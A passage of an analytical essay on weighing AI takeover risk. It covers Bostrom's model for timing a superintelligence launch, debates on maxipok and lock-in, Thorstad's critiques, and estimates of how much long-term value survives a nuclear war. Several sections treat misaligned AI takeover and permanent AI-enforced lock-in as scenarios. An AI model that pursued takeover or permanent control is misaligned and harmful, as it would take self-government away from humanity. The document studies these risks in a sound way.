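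A cost-benefit analysis can take account of the future by counting what living people are willing to pay, for moral reasons, to protect it. The US Department of Justice used similar reasoning in one analysis, when it considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to people who do. Shulman and Thornley calculate that if Americans would each give $5 a year to protect humanity's future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors could wait out a catastrophe and later rebuild. The same method could in principle put a price on self-government, by asking what people would pay to avoid being ruled by an AI that let them live.

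The interests of living people can also count in favour of taking risks. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that very cautious regulation could deprive people of technologies that would improve and extend their lives. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is mainly about this loss.

### Where the 97% comes from

Bostrom's simplest model has two options: never build superintelligence, or launch it immediately with a probability x that everyone dies at once. His figure of 40 years without it is roughly the global life expectancy at birth of 73 minus the median age of a little over 30. The 1,400 years after a successful launch come from the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, about 0.07% a year, because 1 divided by 0.0007 is about 1,400. Launching therefore gives people more expected years when

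(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97.1%

The general version uses death rates. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of life in each case. At a constant death rate m, life expectancy is 1/m. People can then expect q₀/m₀ quality-adjusted years without a launch and (1 − x) × q₁/m₁ with one, so launching is better when

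x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

If life after a successful launch is twice as good, the break-even risk rises to 98.6%, and if it is ten times as good, to 99.7%. Bostrom also considers a medical gain of only 20 years, so that people live another 60 years instead of 40. The break-even risk then falls to 33.3% at the same quality of life, 66.7% at double the quality and 93.3% at ten times. By the same formula, a gain of less than four and a half years would be enough to justify a 10% chance that everyone dies.

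For people now alive, the claim that AI is worth its dangers depends almost entirely on what it could do about ageing and disease, and very little on whether it would prevent wars or pandemics. The model's death rate without superintelligence is 2.5% a year. If we add Ord's estimates for nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and suppose that each would kill five-ninths of humanity, the rate rises by only about 0.05 percentage points. Life expectancy without AI falls from 40 years to a little over 39, and the break-even risk rises by less than 0.1 percentage points. Tripling Ord's estimates would not change the conclusion.

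### Choosing a launch date

A society can also wait while researchers make AI safer. In Bostrom's timing model, the risk starts at p₀ and falls by a constant fraction g each year, so that after t years it is p₀ × e^(−rt), where r = −ln(1 − g). The expected years of life from a launch at time t are

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times 1,400 years. The total is greatest at

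t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or immediately, if this comes out negative. It follows that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), however high it was at the start. If safety improves by 10% a year, that is a risk of about 19%. At 50% a year it is 3.4%, and at 1% a year it is 69%. Each further year of waiting means that about 2.5% of people die before they can benefit, so waiting stops being worthwhile once the extra safety no longer makes up for those deaths.

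Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. If the initial risk is 50%, the best delay is zero when safety improves by 1% a year, because waiting achieves little. It is 9.4 years at 10% a year, but only 1.7 years at 90%, because the work is soon done. Other timing models involve a similar trade-off between present and future dangers. Binder (2021) found in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that it could be rational for humanity to take a risk of a few per cent, and that selfish actors should accept a higher risk.

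Bostrom then changes what counts as a benefit. The table shows the delays he finds best when safety improves by 10% a year. Each row adds an assumption to those in the row above.

| Version of the model | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Discounting at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
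| Life twice as good after launch | No delay | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Diminishing returns to life-years | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

*Discounting* here means caring less about a year of life simply because it comes later. It lengthens the delays in the table by only about two years, but it affects the choice between launching now and never launching much more. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 40 years is worth about 18 years today, and one of 1,400 years is worth only about 33, so the break-even risk drops from 97% to about 44%. Someone who discounts at this rate, thinks the risk is 50% and expects no safety progress should never launch.

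A better quality of life after launch makes the best launch date earlier again, but only up to a point. With discounting at 3% and safety improving by 10% a year, it is best to wait whenever the risk is above about 34%, even if life after launch would be unimaginably good. When the gain is that large, the chance of reaching it matters most, and a safer launch improves that chance. Discounting can also reverse its effect and favor an earlier launch if the quality gain is big enough, because an impatient person doesn't want to postpone the better life.

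*Diminishing returns* means that ten more years matter less to someone who already expects 1,390 years than to someone who expects 30. Few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Bostrom uses a curve from health economics on which a life 35 times as long is worth only about 14 times as much. Using this curve favours caution, but it changes most delays by less than two years when safety improves at 10% a year.

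Giving priority to the worst off generally favors an earlier launch. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one, and the old and sick may die before the odds improve. Bostrom questions whether the young deserve priority because they have had less life so far. In his example, a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they receive a therapy, but only one dose exists. He doesn't think the child has the stronger claim.

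A more serious challenge is the view that a life is complete at about 70 and that further years add little. The young would then have a great deal to lose from a failed launch and the old would have little to gain from a successful one, so the best launch date would be significantly later. Bostrom replies that extra years look unattractive now because old age brings illness and loneliness, which the new medicine is supposed to remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

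In the more elaborate versions of Bostrom's model, safety research speeds up once developers have a complete system to study, and slows down after they have solved the easier problems. The best plan is often to reach a complete system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If tests can reveal how dangerous a system is, the best plan is to launch soon after good results and wait after bad ones, rather than fix a date in advance. He also lists ways a real pause could go wrong, such as pushing the work into secret military programmes or becoming a permanent ban. For these and other reasons, he says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

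### Disputes over the assumptions

Critics have asked why superintelligence should be the only route to a much longer life. Bostrom considers a fall in ordinary mortality before superintelligence is launched, but he doesn't estimate how likely it is. He has agreed that progress in longevity medicine or cryonics (preserving bodies for later revival) would lengthen the best delay before launch, but noted that longevity research has moved slowly and that few people sign up for cryonics.

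If other medicine gave everyone an expected 200 years, the break-even risk for launching now instead of never would fall only from 97% to about 86%. The best launch date would change more. In the basic timing model, with a starting risk of 50% and safety improving by 10% a year, the best delay would grow from 9 years to about 24, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 4%.

The model also assumes that a failed launch would kill everyone immediately. Bostrom points out that misaligned AI might not kill everyone, so the tolerable chance of misalignment could be higher than the tolerable chance of extinction, plausibly as high as 100% on his assumptions. This follows from the measure, which omits so much that a permanent takeover would count as a success if it kept everyone alive and healthy for centuries.

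Some outcomes would be worse than death, and including them in the calculation lowers the tolerable risk. If a failed launch left everyone alive for 1,400 years in a condition as bad as the successful outcome is good, the break-even risk would be just under 49%. This possibility deserves attention because technology that can greatly extend good lives might also extend terrible ones.

In a footnote, Bostrom allows that x could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A 97% chance of killing everyone would then be equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous. Bostrom has replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. Killing people by lottery may also differ morally from letting a technology develop, and it would leave some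 people with vastly longer lives than others.

He is right that these differences could matter. But anyone who cares even slightly about later generations has a reason to think that risking everyone's life is worse than the certain deaths of 97% of people, which would leave nearly a quarter of a billion survivors who could rebuild.

The averages also leave out how the longer lives would be distributed. If a successful launch gave 1,400 years to one person in ten and nothing to anyone else, average life expectancy would be 176 years and the break-even risk about 77%, even though nine people in ten would face the risk for no benefit. Bostrom examines how the best launch date differs between old and young and between rich and poor, but he mostly sets aside who would gain most from a successful launch. His argument that an early launch helps the worst off depends on the treatments reaching them.

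The most basic objection is that Bostrom excludes future generations. Haggstrom also faults the focus on wellbeing, since people have preferences about what happens to others and to the world after they die. He thinks the average person would find it outrageous to accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. Bostrom does discuss people's concern for their relatives, and expects old people's wishes for their grandchildren and young people's wishes for their grandparents to roughly cancel out, but this leaves out concern for people not yet born.

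Critics add that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have risked humanity's survival for slim chances of immortality. If they had done so repeatedly, people alive today might never have existed.

Bostrom has replied that the person-affecting view could be one part of a more plausible overall view, which makes its implications worth working out. He also thinks governments come closer to serving existing citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally, since they spend far more on current needs than on climate change or nuclear waste. This is probably true, but caring less about future people is different from not caring about them at all, and few politicians would be indifferent if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily.

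Even a modest concern for later generations can justify launching considerably later. In the basic timing model, if the risk of extinction starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, people maximise their own life expectancy, at about 910 years, by launching after 9.4 years, when the risk is 19%. If they would give up a tenth of those expected years for later generations, they could wait about ten years longer and launch with a risk of about 6%.

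## Measuring catastrophes by the share of long-term value lost

The long-term value scale is for people who want to count later generations in full. It sets the value of the expected future at 1 and that of an empty future at 0, and scores each catastrophe by the fraction of the expected future's value it destroys. A disaster that makes the whole future 3% worse scores 0.03, whether it kills a billion people or nobody.

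Greaves gives a careful version of the fraction. Take the expected value of the future as things stand, subtract its expected value if the catastrophe occurs, and divide by the loss from an immediate, painless extinction:

Share lost = (V_now − V_catastrophe) / (V_now − V_extinction)

Because the numerator and denominator are both differences, there is no need to decide what an empty universe is worth in absolute terms. The pleasures of unknown aliens cancel out because they would occur with or without humanity, but the effects of humans on other animals still count. Greaves calls an event an existential catastrophe if the share lost is large, perhaps 90%, though she thinks 50% would also be a reasonable threshold. A net-risk calculation needs no threshold, since a loss of 0.4 enters the sum as 0.4.

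The phrase "if the catastrophe occurs" can refer to what the catastrophe would cause or to what its occurrence would be evidence of. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that takes over the world and uses AI to make its rule permanent. Only its inner circle knows. When the public finds out, everyone's expectations for the future collapse, even though the takeover had already caused the loss. She therefore prefers to ask what an event would cause rather than what people would infer from it. Similarly, a nuclear war would be evidence that governments cooperate badly, which is a reason to expect further trouble, but only the damage from the war itself counts toward its score.

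This scale gives different scores to catastrophes that look similar when measured by deaths or life-years lost. An AI takeover that permanently reduced the future to a fifth of its expected value would score 0.8, while one that ended after 80 years without lasting harm would score close to 0. A disease that made everyone infertile but killed nobody would score 1, and a peaceful change that left people alive but removed everything of value from the future would also score 1.

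The drawback of this measure is that it gives present deaths almost no weight. By one estimate, 10¹⁴ people would live in the future if humanity stayed on Earth for another million years. Four billion deaths are 0.004% of that number. Someone who thinks we owe more to people alive now than to people in the distant future has to account for that separately.

### Units of extinction

Smaller disasters can be easier to compare if extinction is the unit. In *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, Arepo (2025) proposes dividing the drop a disaster causes in humanity's chance of eventually flourishing by the chance it has now. Flourishing means settling other stars and lasting there for much of the time the universe remains habitable. In one example, the collapse of civilisation lowers that chance from 96% to 15%. The example's assumptions are optimistic, except that a rebuilt civilisation would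 advance 16 times more slowly. The loss is (96 − 15)/96, or about 0.84 extinctions, so cutting the probability of such a collapse by six percentage points is worth about as much as cutting the probability of extinction by five.

The number of units is 1 minus the recovery factor. It can exceed 1 for an outcome worse than extinction and is negative for an event that improves the future. But Arepo deliberately treats the quality of future lives as constant, so the formula would not count the loss if a disaster's survivors reached the stars with worse values or institutions.

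Alexandrie and Eden (2025), in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, divide a disaster's proportional reduction in the number of all present and future people by its proportional reduction in the number of people now alive. Extinction has a ratio of 1 because both losses are total. A disaster that killed a quarter of the population and left all later populations 5% smaller would have a ratio of 0.2.

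A donor can use the ratio to judge where money would do the most good, but only under a further assumption about governments. The assumption is that they care only about people now alive, and have divided their safety budget so that an extra dollar saves the same expected share of those people whichever risk it goes to. If so, a dollar spent against the disaster with a ratio of 0.2 does a fifth as much long-run good as a dollar spent against extinction, and the donor doesn't need to estimate either probability. Alexandrie and Eden argue that, depending on how populations recover, some disasters short of extinction have a ratio of 1 or more. The assumption about governments is doubtful, though. If they neglect very large disasters more than small ones, an extra dollar spent against the large ones does more good than the ratio suggests.

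### Bostrom's rule

Long before his paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom proposed a simpler rule for choosing between actions that affect the long-term future. The rule, *maxipok*, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offered it as a rule of thumb for people acting out of impartial concern. In 2003 he wrote that for utilitarians who add up everyone's wellbeing, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

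The rule makes sense if nearly all possible futures are either very good or nearly worthless. Each existential catastrophe then reduces the value of the future by about 1 and everything else reduces it by about 0, so the expected value of the future is just the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Comparing "p(doom) with AI" and "p(doom) without AI" would be enough, provided "doom" excluded wars that civilization could recover from. Bostrom himself said that the concept of existential risk is less useful if plausible futures vary continuously in how good they are.

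*Beyond Existential Risk* calls this assumption Dichotomy and states it more strictly. Dichotomy requires that possible futures form two clusters, one near zero value and one at some high value, with little probability in between, and that no action can move the future outside them. If differences within each cluster are also small, almost nothing can be gained except by moving probability from the bad cluster to the good one. Maxipok then becomes the claim that, in the most important decisions, any action close to the best overall must also be close to the best at reducing existential risk.

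The paper tests the claim with its earlier two-part formula. It calls the part that comes from changing the probability of catastrophe an action's *existential impact*, and the part that comes from changing the value of a future without catastrophe its *trajectory impact*. For the world government in the earlier example, these are +0.01 and −0.05. Someone following maxipok would consider only the +0.01 and set up the government.

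On these figures, the government would be worth having only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5%. The example also depends on the authoritarian rule lasting as long as civilisation does. If the chance of that were only one in ten, the expected loss would fall to about 0.5% and the government would be the better choice. So the objection to maxipok holds only if futures of middling value are possible and choices made now have lasting effects on which of them occurs.

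### Whether futures are all or nothing

One defence of Dichotomy is that good civilisations keep improving. Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible course over time. *Beyond Existential Risk* compares this to gravity: an object that passes close enough to a planet ends up in orbit or on the surface, while one farther out escapes. On this view, a civilisation that could reach 1% of the possible value would go on to reach something like 90%.

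The paper's main counterexample is an immortal dictator with complete control of the world. The outcome depends on what the dictator wants, and could be anything from the best to the worst. The dictator might learn what is morally valuable and not care, or might avoid learning it for fear of being persuaded. Less powerful people could fail in the same ways.

Economics gives the defence some support. People tend to satisfy their wants for themselves before their wants for the world, so someone who owned a galaxy might spend nearly all of it on doing good, even if they cared only slightly about it. But some selfish wants have no limit, such as the wish to live as long as possible or to collect star systems as a hobby. And someone who does spend a galaxy on moral aims may have the wrong ones, such as filling it with temples to a favourite god.

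Another defence is that value has a ceiling, and that a very good future comes close to it. The paper describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people, with little suffering among animals or machines and a restored natural world. Few people would swap a guarantee of this for a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better. If no future is much better than the common-sense utopia, most futures in which humanity survives might be close to the best possible.

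This defence works only if the ceiling is low enough that most surviving futures come near it, yet high enough that the world isn't near it already. A ceiling also has the odd consequence that how much good an action does today would depend on how well ancient societies and distant aliens have fared, because their wellbeing takes up some of the room below the ceiling. If that background wellbeing is very large, humanity can change the total only slightly, and over such a small range the curve is almost a straight line, so the ceiling makes little difference to what anyone should do. The defence is even weaker if there is no corresponding floor on how bad things can get.

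The remaining defence concerns efficiency. Suppose one use of matter and energy produces over a thousand times as much value as almost any other likely use. The paper calls what that use produces "valorium". A future that produced valorium would be enormously good, and nearly every other future would be close to worthless by comparison. The fact that most arrangements of matter have no value isn't enough to support this defence, because people can deliberately produce rare arrangements, as General Motors does when it makes cars.

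The evidence is mixed on whether the most intense human experiences are far more intense than others. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love, and Dostoevsky thought a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy might be worth ten years of life. In one survey, over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But sensations of light, sound and weight grow roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus, and pleasant feelings may do the same.

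The paper also describes a choice between ten years as good as the best experiences of your life and three days of the best possible experience followed by almost ten years that feel neither good nor bad. Three days is a little less than a thousandth of ten years, so people who prefer the first option seem not to believe that the best possible experience is a thousand times better than their own best. But they may just lack imagination, since there was no evolutionary reason for humans to be capable of the greatest possible joy. The paper takes no position on the efficiency claim.

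Even if the efficiency claim is true, different groups may divide up the future. If one group controlled 30% of the reachable stars and used them to produce valorium while the others produced almost nothing of value, the future would be worth about 30% of the maximum. A slightly larger share for the first group would make the future slightly better without any change in existential risk. This seems to me a stronger reply than the one about the immortal dictator, but it requires power to stay divided. If a single government or AI system controlled everything, and the efficiency claim were true, most futures would again be worth either close to the maximum or close to nothing.

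Uncertainty also counts against Dichotomy. Someone who gives some credence to a two-cluster picture and some to a spread of middling futures should expect, on average, a spread, unless far more is at stake in the two-cluster case, so that it dominates the average. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that giving hypotheses extra weight for higher stakes has no stopping point. If a thousandfold advantage for valorium deserves extra weight, a ten-billionfold advantage deserves even more, and so on until the most extreme hypotheses decide everything.

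### Whether anything short of extinction lasts

A defender of maxipok could accept all this and still doubt that people today can influence which of the middling futures occurs. Dictatorships fall and values change, so perhaps every effect except extinction fades. But this doubt supports a different rule from maxipok, that of maximising the chance that some civilisation descended from ours survives. An AI system that killed everyone and carried on by itself would satisfy that rule, so preventing an AI takeover would no longer be a priority.

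The paper also argues that the doubt is mistaken, because advanced AI could make institutions permanent in a way humans never could. An AI system assigned to enforce a constitution could copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places and check its goals against the original. Space settlement might have a similar effect. If a group that holds a star system can defend it against a much stronger attacker, the first division of territory could last indefinitely. The paper estimates that some *lock-in* of this kind is at least as likely this century as extinction.

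In *Against Maxipok*, a companion post, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) conclude that people who care about the long-term future should work on a wider set of "grand challenges". The paper defines these as events in which people's decisions change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Candidates include the legal rights of digital beings and the rules for owning resources in space. The evidence for lock-in is mostly an argument about what future technology would allow, so it is hard to check whether a particular case meets the 0.1% threshold. But a net-risk calculation for AI should still include the possibility of lock-in, since AI is the technology most likely to make such arrangements permanent.

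### Survival and flourishing

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) defines *Surviving* as the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and *Flourishing* as the expected value of the future if humanity avoids that loss. He supposes that Surviving is 80% and that Flourishing is 10% of the value of the best feasible future, and says this is close to his own view.

Eliminating all risk to survival would add 20 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 10%, a gain of 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 90 percentage points of value to a future with an 80% chance of happening, a gain of 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. The second gain is 36 times the first. With S for Surviving and F for Flourishing, the general formula is

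Ratio = S(1 − F) / ((1 − S)F)

The ratio rises to 361 if S is 95% and F is 5%, and to 9,801 if S is 99% and F is 1%. Under the original figures, raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing every risk to survival.

The ratio compares the sizes of two problems but does not measure how easily anyone could solve them. MacAskill regards the difficulty of improving the future as the strongest objection to his view, and concludes only that the two kinds of work have roughly similar priority. He also notes that a world that narrowly escapes extinction is probably badly coordinated, so its future may be worth less than F. That would make the gain from survival smaller than 2%.

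MacAskill gives the best feasible future a value of 1, where "best feasible" means better than 99.99% of the ways things could go. On the long-term value scale, the expected future has a value of 1, so dividing his percentages by F converts them to this scale.

| | Best feasible future = 1 | Expected future = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 10 |
| Future expected without a catastrophe | 0.1 | 1 |
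| Empty future | 0 | 0 |
| Gain from removing all risk to survival | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Gain from making surviving futures the best feasible | 0.72 | 7.2 |

The ratio of 36 is the same in both columns, but mixing the columns causes serious errors. Suppose a future run by misaligned AI would be worth 5% of the best feasible future, and a future under human control would be worth 10%. The takeover value is then 0.5, so the takeover destroys half of the value humanity could expect. Someone who compared the AI-run future with the best feasible one would instead put the loss at 95%. These percentages are only illustrative, and the actual takeover value may be far below 0.5.

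### How long the future lasts

A score of 1 for extinction shows that everything is lost without showing how much there was to lose. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who think existential risk is high have usually overestimated this amount. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, starts with a model in which every century has the same value v and carries the same risk of extinction r. The expected value of the future is then

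v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries of human life. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

If people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks unchanged, the chance of extinction falls by f × r. Avoiding extinction saves this century and the expected future after it, which are together worth v/r. The cut is therefore worth f × r × v/r = f × v, which doesn't depend on the level of risk. Halving a risk of either 20% or 2% is worth half a century of human life. But a cut of one percentage point is worth less when the risk is higher. Going from 20% to 19% gains a twentieth of a century, while going from 2% to 1% gains half a century.

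These figures are higher if civilisation grows more valuable over time, but mainly when the risk per century is low. If the value of each century were proportional to the square of its number, a 10% cut in this century's risk would be worth 4.5 times the value of the present century at a risk of 20% per century, and nearly 50,000 times at 0.2%.

Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) applies the same reasoning to published calculations. Bostrom argued that if Earth could support 10¹⁶ future lives, cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred million lives. This holds if the cut is to the total risk over the next billion years. But a cut of that size would give humanity at least a one in a hundred million chance of lasting that long, which means keeping the risk below about two in a million in every century.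 Estimates for the present century are around a hundred thousand times higher, so the seemingly tiny cut in total risk would require an enormous cut in the risk per century, and most of that would be up to people not yet born.

Leaving out other dangers has a similar effect. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated that spending $250 billion to cut the risk from biological catastrophes by 1% would save a year of life for between 13 cents and $5, in the most favourable of their three models. They assumed that humanity would otherwise last a million years. If the total existential risk is 20% per century, people saved from a pandemic soon face other dangers, and Thorstad's corrected cost is $50 to $200 per year of life. If the spending lowers the risk only in this century, the cost is $250 to $1,000, which is more than the roughly $100 for good global health programmes.

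Thorstad's third correction is to the assumption, made in many calculations, that the human population will grow to fill whatever space it has. Birth rates are falling almost everywhere. If fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman, then according to one projection only 20 to 30 billion more people will be born. Four billion deaths, earlier put at 0.004% of the future, would then be equivalent to at least 13% of it. Thorstad acknowledges that such long projections may be wrong, and that digital minds could multiply much faster than humans.

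These corrections change how extinction compares with a war, though not the score for extinction itself. In Thorstad's first model, a disaster that halves the value of the present century and has no later effects destroys a share r/2 of expected long-term value, where r is the risk per century. The share is 0.05% if the risk is 0.1%, and 10% if the risk is 20%. So someone who expects high risk to continue forever should worry much more about recoverable catastrophes, relative to extinction, than someone who expects a long and safe future.

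### If the danger passes

The usual reply is that risk won't stay high. Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" in which a civilisation gains the power to destroy itself before it learns to control that power. If humanity survives this period, it could be safe for a very long time. Thorstad agrees that this would restore much of the value of reducing risk, provided the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century after that, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 16 centuries of human life. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the same cut is worth a tenth of a century, because humanity will almost certainly not survive the period.

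Thorstad doubts that risk will fall so far so soon. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but neither explains how this would reduce risk a hundredfold or more. Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model predicts that richer societies will spend more on safety until the risk approaches zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, when the largest risks come from new technology, and that it assumes societies spend their money optimally. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but natural risks are a tiny part of Ord's total, and a few colonists on Mars would not stop a superintelligent AI that had already taken control of Earth.

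These are good reasons not to be confident that the danger will pass, but the reply doesn't require that confidence. Someone who gives the two-century version a 10% chance, and otherwise expects the risk to stay at 20%, should value the same 10% cut at about 1.7 centuries, which is 17 times its value if the danger is certain to continue but still far from astronomical.

Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself might end the time of perils by managing all the other risks. Supporters of AI make this claim, and how much takeover risk is worth accepting depends heavily on whether anything else could do the same. Suppose that existential risk without AI is 5% per century forever, that a successful launch of superintelligence would lower it to 0.1%, and that a takeover would leave nothing of value. The future is then worth 19 centuries without AI and 999 after a successful launch, so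 launching is better than never launching unless the chance of takeover exceeds 98%. But if the risk without AI would also fall to 0.1% after two centuries, the future without AI is worth about 903 centuries, and the highest acceptable chance of takeover drops to just under 10%.

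## How much of the future survives a nuclear war

Nuclear war is the usual example of a danger that advanced AI might remove. On the long-term value scale, the benefit of removing it depends on the recovery factor. The examples above set this factor at 0.9 for convenience, much as Parfit assumed that the survivors of his war would recover. There is little evidence for any particular figure, but enough to break the factor into parts and see which matter most.

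If a war brings down civilisation everywhere, the recovery factor is the product of four numbers:

r = s × i × v × d

Here s is the chance that some people survive, and i is the chance that their descendants restore industry. The third number, v, is the worth of the future that the rebuilt society's values and institutions would produce, divided by the worth of the future expected without a war. The last, d, is the rebuilt society's chance of getting through later dangers, such as engineered pandemics and AI, divided by our own society's chance. Both v and d can be greater than 1.

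Suppose that s is 0.99, i is 0.9, v is 0.95, and the rebuilt society copes with later dangers exactly as well as ours would, so that d is 1. Then

r = 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.85

The war destroys about 15% of long-term value, and extinction is about six and a half times as bad as the war. Of the 15 percentage points, failure to rebuild accounts for about ten, worse values for four or five, and extinction for only one. Doubling the chance of extinction from 1% to 2% would lower r by less than a percentage point.

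These figures apply only if civilisation collapses, and many nuclear wars would leave whole continents with working industry. If a war had a 20% chance of causing a global collapse, and the factor was 0.97 otherwise, the average factor would be about 0.95. Ord's estimates for this century, given earlier, suggest a smaller loss, since they imply that about one in 50 full-scale nuclear wars would ruin the long-term future. But they leave out wars after which humanity recovers to a somewhat worse world.

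### Deaths and nuclear winter

Most of the world's population would survive the explosions. By one estimate, the largest first strike any country could launch would destroy about 65,000 square kilometres, or 3.4% of the world's urban land. Famine is the greater threat. In 2022 a team led by the climate scientist Lili Xia estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, most of them by starvation, if burning cities put 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere.

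That death toll assumes countries stop trading food. If governments knew how to produce large amounts of food with little sunlight, they would have less reason to stop trading, and far fewer people might starve. So the toll could be much lower or much higher than an average suggests.

Scientists also disagree about how much soot would rise high enough to stay in the air for years. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a fire of this kind in 2018 and found that little would. Supporters of the nuclear winter theory replied that the simulated district contained too little fuel. Luisa Rodriguez, who has researched nuclear war and the collapse of civilisation, told Wiblin and Harris (2021), in *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, that any bias in the field probably exaggerates the cooling. Much of the research dates from the 1980s, when arsenals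 were far larger and alarming results were useful to people who wanted to prevent a war. That doesn't explain later work such as a 2007 study by Alan Robock, Luke Oman and Georgiy Stenchikov, who used a modern climate model and the arsenals of the time and still found that the effects would be catastrophic.

The dispute matters a great deal for the number of deaths but much less for s. *Summary of major environmental impacts of nuclear winter* assumes that the theory is largely correct and still concludes that a nuclear war could at worst bring down civilisation, and probably would not cause extinction. Oman himself put the chance that the 150-million-tonne scenario would leave nobody alive at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. He reasoned that humans had survived the Toba supereruption about 70,000 years ago, which may have cooled the climate by a similar amount. He added that Toba might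 have cooled it less than he had assumed. If it did, and the human population still shrank sharply at the time, his estimate would be too low.

### Three collapses

In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* (2020), Rodriguez asked whether humanity would die out within about a generation if nearly all the world's industrial food, water, power, transport and government failed for more than six months.

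| Initial deaths | Initial survivors | Other damage | Survivors she expects later | Extinction within a generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Tens of millions | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure, nuclear winter | Hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Ruined infrastructure, a worse winter, biological weapons | Tens of thousands | Fairly unlikely |

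The survivors would first have what she calls a grace period, when they could live on the supplies left behind. It would last longer if fewer people survived. If half the population died, the food in shops would feed the rest for less than a week. If 99% died, stored food could last for years, giving people time to learn to farm and fish. Between one and two billion people already live by subsistence farming and would need less teaching.

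Stored food and good equipment are not always enough to keep people alive. More than 100 men of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic, in a region where the Inuit lived well, because they could not hunt as the Inuit did. Rodriguez treats such cases as a warning, but mainly for people stranded in a place they don't know. After a war, many survivors would be farmers on their own land.

The damage would also vary from place to place. In the climate models she consulted, a war between the United States and Russia cools the Northern Hemisphere by 10 to 30°C and the Southern Hemisphere by 5 to 10°C, so people could probably still farm in parts of Australia and New Zealand. She scales an older study down to present arsenals and estimates that lethal fallout might cover up to 7.5% of the Northern Hemisphere's land. A few hundred people in one place would be enough to continue the species. For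 example, today's ten million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago.

Some arithmetic shows how pessimistic a person would have to be to expect extinction. If 800,000 survivors lived in 800 groups of 1,000, and each group had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance of extinction would be 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. If they lived in 80 groups of 10,000 with the same 99% chance, it would be 45%. Rodriguez thinks 99% is far too high for a group of 10,000, and at 90% the chance of extinction falls to about 1 in 5,000. But if the survivors lived in eight groups of 100,000, an 80% chance of each group dying out would give a 17% chance of extinction.

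This calculation assumes that each group's fate is independent of the others', but a nuclear winter or a lingering engineered disease would affect many groups at once. If there is a 2% chance that some common cause kills everybody, the chance of extinction is at least 2%, however many groups there are. So s depends mostly on common causes, which the calculation leaves out.

The worst scenario also leaves little margin for survival. Rodriguez expects natural disasters to reduce the 800,000 survivors to tens of thousands, and she thinks extinction becomes more likely than not if a catastrophe leaves somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 people. These judgements are compatible because people who have survived several hard decades know more than new survivors do. But she spent only about an hour on natural disasters and an hour or two on conflict between survivors, and she describes the study as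 a first step.

For a nuclear war without biological weapons, an s of 0.99 is probably pessimistic. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, have put the chance that nuclear war causes human extinction at about four in a million per year. If the chance of a nuclear war is roughly 1% a year, that means about one in 2,800 nuclear wars would cause extinction. A much lower published estimate, six in a trillion per year, is harder to accept, because when a model gives a probability that small, nearly all the real risk comes from the chance that the model is wrong.

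A general war might also release secret stocks of biological weapons while destroying the laboratories and hospitals that could respond to them. That is a reason to keep s below the figures for nuclear winter alone. Still, raising s to 1 would increase r only from 0.85 to 0.86.

### Whether survivors would rebuild industry

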